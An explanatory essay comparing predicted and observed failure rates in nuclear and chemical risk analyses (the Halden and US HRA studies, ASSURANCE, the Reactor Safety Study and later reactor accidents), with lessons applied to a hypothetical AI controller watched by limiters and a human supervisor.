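Predictions of human error are easier to test, because many crews can go through the same emergency in a simulator. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes a test with 14 licensed crews at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used HRA methods to predict the probability that a crew would fail at certain actions. The staff who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions, and another group reviewed the predictions before learning how the crews had done.

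The crews faced a simple and a complex version of each of two faults. In one fault, a tube bursts in a steam generator, which uses heat from the reactor to boil water for the turbine. The crew has to find the leaking generator and isolate it. All 14 crews managed this in the simple version. In the complex version, the radiation instruments that help reveal the leak also failed, and 7 crews did not manage it.

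One team used ASEP, a simplified form of THERP, to estimate the probability of this failure at 0.02. If that figure were right, the probability of seven or more failures among 14 crews would be about four in a billion. The team had assumed that crews would have nothing left to diagnose once they started following the emergency procedure, but the crews had to keep interpreting the state of the plant as they worked. Many other teams also underestimated the probability of failure for the hardest actions.

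Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each action, the teams' estimates differed by a factor of up to 100 for the burst tube and about 10 for the other fault. No method was consistently high or low, so a utility cannot pick a "cautious" method and treat its results as an upper limit.

Taken together, the estimates mostly fell as the actions got easier, although many individual teams got the order wrong. The organisers had ranked the actions by how much trouble the crews had, as well as by failures, because 14 crews are too few to rank them by failure counts alone. Zero failures in 14 attempts gave a 90 per cent range for the failure probability from about 0.0001 to 0.13, so two analysts' estimates could differ a thousandfold and both be consistent with that result.

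The other fault was a loss of feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil. The crew has to start emergency cooling of the reactor before the generators boil dry. In the complex version, two of the three relevant water-level readings were false. Of the ten crews whose results the organisers could use, seven acted too late. The other three acted in time, but only one of them had spotted the false readings. This fault is the closest parallel to the frozen server in the water zone. The observed failure rate of 0.7 is not far from the 0.5 that the analyst assumed for the operator, though the task is very different.

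All seven late crews then started the cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most HRA teams had used THERP's dependence formulas and expected these crews to do worse. Under high dependence, each crew would have had at least an even chance of failing again, so the chance of all seven succeeding would have been at most 1 in 128. The NRC suggests that analysts weigh a first failure against the new information that arrives as conditions change. Assuming high dependence between an AI and its supervisor still makes sense while she has only a frozen reading, but it may be too pessimistic once a resident has phoned to complain or a separate gauge shows the true pressure.

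### Two teams, one method

Almost every method in the Halden study had only one team, so a bad prediction could have come from either the method or the analysts. The NRC therefore ran a second study at a US plant's training simulator, with four crews and nine HRA teams. At least two teams used each of the four methods, and all the teams could visit the plant and interview its trainers.

| What the crew had to do | Crews that failed |
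|---|---|
| Stop the reactor coolant pumps and start a backup pump after losing the cooling for the pumps' seals | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a burst steam generator within 40 minutes, while still dealing with a loss of feedwater | 3 of 4 |
| Start emergency cooling after a loss of feedwater, with a misleading flow reading | 0 of 4 |
| Isolate a burst steam generator with no other complication | 0 of 3 |

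These failure rates show how much a crowded situation can slow people down. In the first task, the plant's procedure allows one minute to stop the pumps, but two of the crews took seven and nine minutes, and operators in one of them walked past the signs of lost cooling a couple of times. The rates don't estimate how often real accidents would get out of control, because the study used stricter time limits than many ordinary plant analyses.

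Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report that most methods ranked the actions correctly by difficulty, apart from some confusion between the two hardest. The order was fairly easy to get right, because nearly every crew failed at two of the four actions and none failed at the others. Estimates from teams using the same method were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The widest disagreement was over the easiest action, where the nine teams' estimates differed about a thousandfold. Liao and colleagues infer from this that analysts have no agreed error rate for good conditions, which a water-zone operator has on most nights.

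Small differences in judgement could greatly change the predicted probability. For one action, one team using ASEP estimated that the crew would have 23 minutes for diagnosis, and another estimated 36. The method's curve gave failure probabilities of 0.0133 and 0.0005 for these times, a 27-fold difference, though the NRC's report calls it two orders of magnitude. The second team then credited the crews' training and lowered its figure to 0.00004, more than 300 times below the first team's. Another team was too optimistic about the hardest action because a trainer had underestimated how long it would take. A utility should therefore time its operators in a drill rather than ask someone how long they need.

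Some teams also arrived at similar total probabilities for different reasons. One expected crews to misread the situation, while another expected them to make a mistake while carrying out the response. These teams would probably recommend different improvements to the plant.

Julius, Moieni and colleagues (2014) explain in *Next Generation Human Reliability Analysis* that one common method can give an error probability below one in ten million when a crew has plenty of time. The industry's software replaces such small results with a minimum that the analyst chooses, typically one in 10,000, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding.

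Feedback may improve the predictions. In *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, Forester, Dang and colleagues describe a team whose predictions for the burst tube mostly did not match the Halden crews' results well. After the team saw those results and adjusted its approach, its predictions for the loss of feedwater were very close. One team's improvement is weak evidence, but a utility could easily try this by having its analyst write down a prediction before each simulator exercise and compare it with the results.

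### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

Equipment has longer failure records than people do, but analysts disagree about equipment too. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, report on ASSURANCE, a European project in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The teams shared the plant's documents and could visit the site. Six of them calculated frequencies for a common set of 11 accidents, including these four:

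| Accident | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm that unloads a truck breaks or comes loose | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 270 years | 25,000 |
| A 10-inch ammonia pipe breaks | Once in 50 million years | Once in 2,500 years | 20,000 |
| The refrigerated tank ruptures | Once in 100 million years | Once in 1 million years | 100 |
| One of the ten pressurised tanks ruptures | Once in 2 million years | Once in 77,000 years | 26 |

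Much of the disagreement came from what each team counted. For the 10-inch pipe, one team assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year, while another assumed 800 metres in use all year. They used nearly the same failure rate per metre, but the second team's result was 3,500 times higher. Teams also took failure rates from different databases and included different causes of failure. A utility that hires two consultants can avoid some of this disagreement by specifying the boundaries and operating hours before they start.

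Lauridsen and colleagues' figures only partly support their finding that the six teams agreed well on which accidents were most and least likely. Four teams ranked a break at the ship's unloading arm as the most likely accident, but another ranked it seventh out of 11. The project also reports that all the teams agreed that the sudden rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely accident, although one team had given the 10-inch pipe a lower frequency.

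The seventh team counted how many independent barriers would have to fail instead of calculating frequencies. It ranked accidents involving the truck's tank among the most likely and those involving the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of the other teams' order. Lauridsen and colleagues object that the number of barriers means little without judging how good each one is. The same method would count three barriers against a frozen reading in the water zone, even though one of them has no effect.

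ASSURANCE compared the teams with one another, not with accident records, so it cannot show which team was right. It does give a reason to distrust an analyst's own error range. In an earlier benchmark on system reliability, in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre took part before helping to run ASSURANCE, each team's stated range was much narrower than the spread between the teams. Recalculating a fault tree thousands of times with varied inputs covers the uncertainty in those inputs, but not the chance that another competent analyst would have drawn a different tree.

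### The Reactor Safety Study and the accidents that followed

Nuclear reactors have operated long enough for some predictions to be compared with real accidents. The Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 report that brought event trees into general use, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Before the study, regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in the largest coolant pipe. The study estimated that small breaks were about ten times as frequent as large ones, and concluded that small leaks, ordinary upsets and human error contributed more to the risk than large breaks did.

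In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater, and a relief valve that should have closed again stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received no signal to stay open, not that it had closed. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

The study's defenders can fairly claim that it had identified this type of accident. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island concluded from the study's figures that such an accident should have been expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years that US plants had run by then. A plant owner who had acted on the study's ranking would have trained operators to recognise small leaks.

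Critics can reply that the study's overall figure gave only about a 2 per cent chance of a core melt in that time. Its treatment of operators also dealt mostly with people omitting a necessary step, not turning down working equipment. A review led by physicist Harold Lewis had found in 1978 that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. One accident cannot refute a 2 per cent prediction, but the study was better at identifying the kind of accident than at estimating how often it would happen.

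How well the later record fits the 1975 figure depends on whether one counts accidents or melted cores. Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the figure would predict about one melted core. There have been three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the figure were right, the probability of three or more would be about 8 per cent. But three reactors melted at Fukushima, bringing the total to five cores, and the probability of five or more independent melts would be only 0.4 per cent. The Fukushima melts were not independent, because one tsunami cut off the power that cooled all three reactors.

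Defenders object to such pooling because the study covered two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. The United States alone has had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, an outcome with a probability of about one in five at the predicted rate. The objection is reasonable, but critics can answer that people find a reason to set each accident aside after it happens. Later studies of individual US plants mostly predicted core damage between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years, and the American record is still too short to test the lower rates in that range.

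The NRC therefore also studies precursors, which are events that took a plant part of the way to an accident. The analyst marks the safeguards that failed in the event and calculates the probability that the remaining ones would have failed too. Suppose ten zones like the water zone run for three years, and a stuck reading starts a standby pump three times. Each time, only the pump prevented the hazard, and it fails with probability 0.02. The three events count as 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 of an accident in 30 zone-years. That is 0.002 a year per zone, the same rate as in the corrected event tree.

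The first such study of US reactors, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979 and estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times the 1975 figure. Three Mile Island accounted for much of this estimate, and industry reviewers considered it far too high. Later totals were much lower, after plants had improved their equipment and training. The method uses the tree's probabilities for the safeguards that did not fail, so agreement between its results and the tree's is only partly independent evidence.

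Precursors may be more useful as warnings than as statistics. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. The operators at Three Mile Island had not heard about this incident when the same thing happened there 18 months later.

### What carries over to an AI controller

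If the tree has the right structure, a utility can usually trust its ranking of safeguards more than the frequencies behind that ranking. In the water zone, the standby pump ranks first whether the operator's probability of failure is 0.25 or 0.75, but leaving out the shared server changes the order. The tree then assumes independence, and losing the limiter makes the hazard 100 times more frequent, while losing the standby pump makes it 50 times more frequent. A utility using that tree would spend its money on the limiter first.

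Pooled histories are less useful for a controller that changes every three months than for reactors, which keep much the same design for decades, and even the reactor record can be disputed. The utility can keep the failure histories of its servers, pumps and limiters, because retraining the AI does not change that equipment. After each retraining, it should start new counts for the AI's unsafe orders and for the operator's response, since she may trust the new version more or less than the old one.

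Frequent events can still show a difference between versions. Suppose the supplier installs a new model in 50 of its 100 zones and leaves the old one in the rest, so that both operate in the same weather. In three months, the limiters reject 40 orders from the old model and 70 from the new one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so the supplier would have good reason to stop the rollout and investigate.

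As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of predicted and observed failure rates for an AI controller in service. The supplier in this example could produce one within a year. Before each release, it would predict how many orders the limiters would reject, and three months later publish the actual count with the model version and the hours in service.
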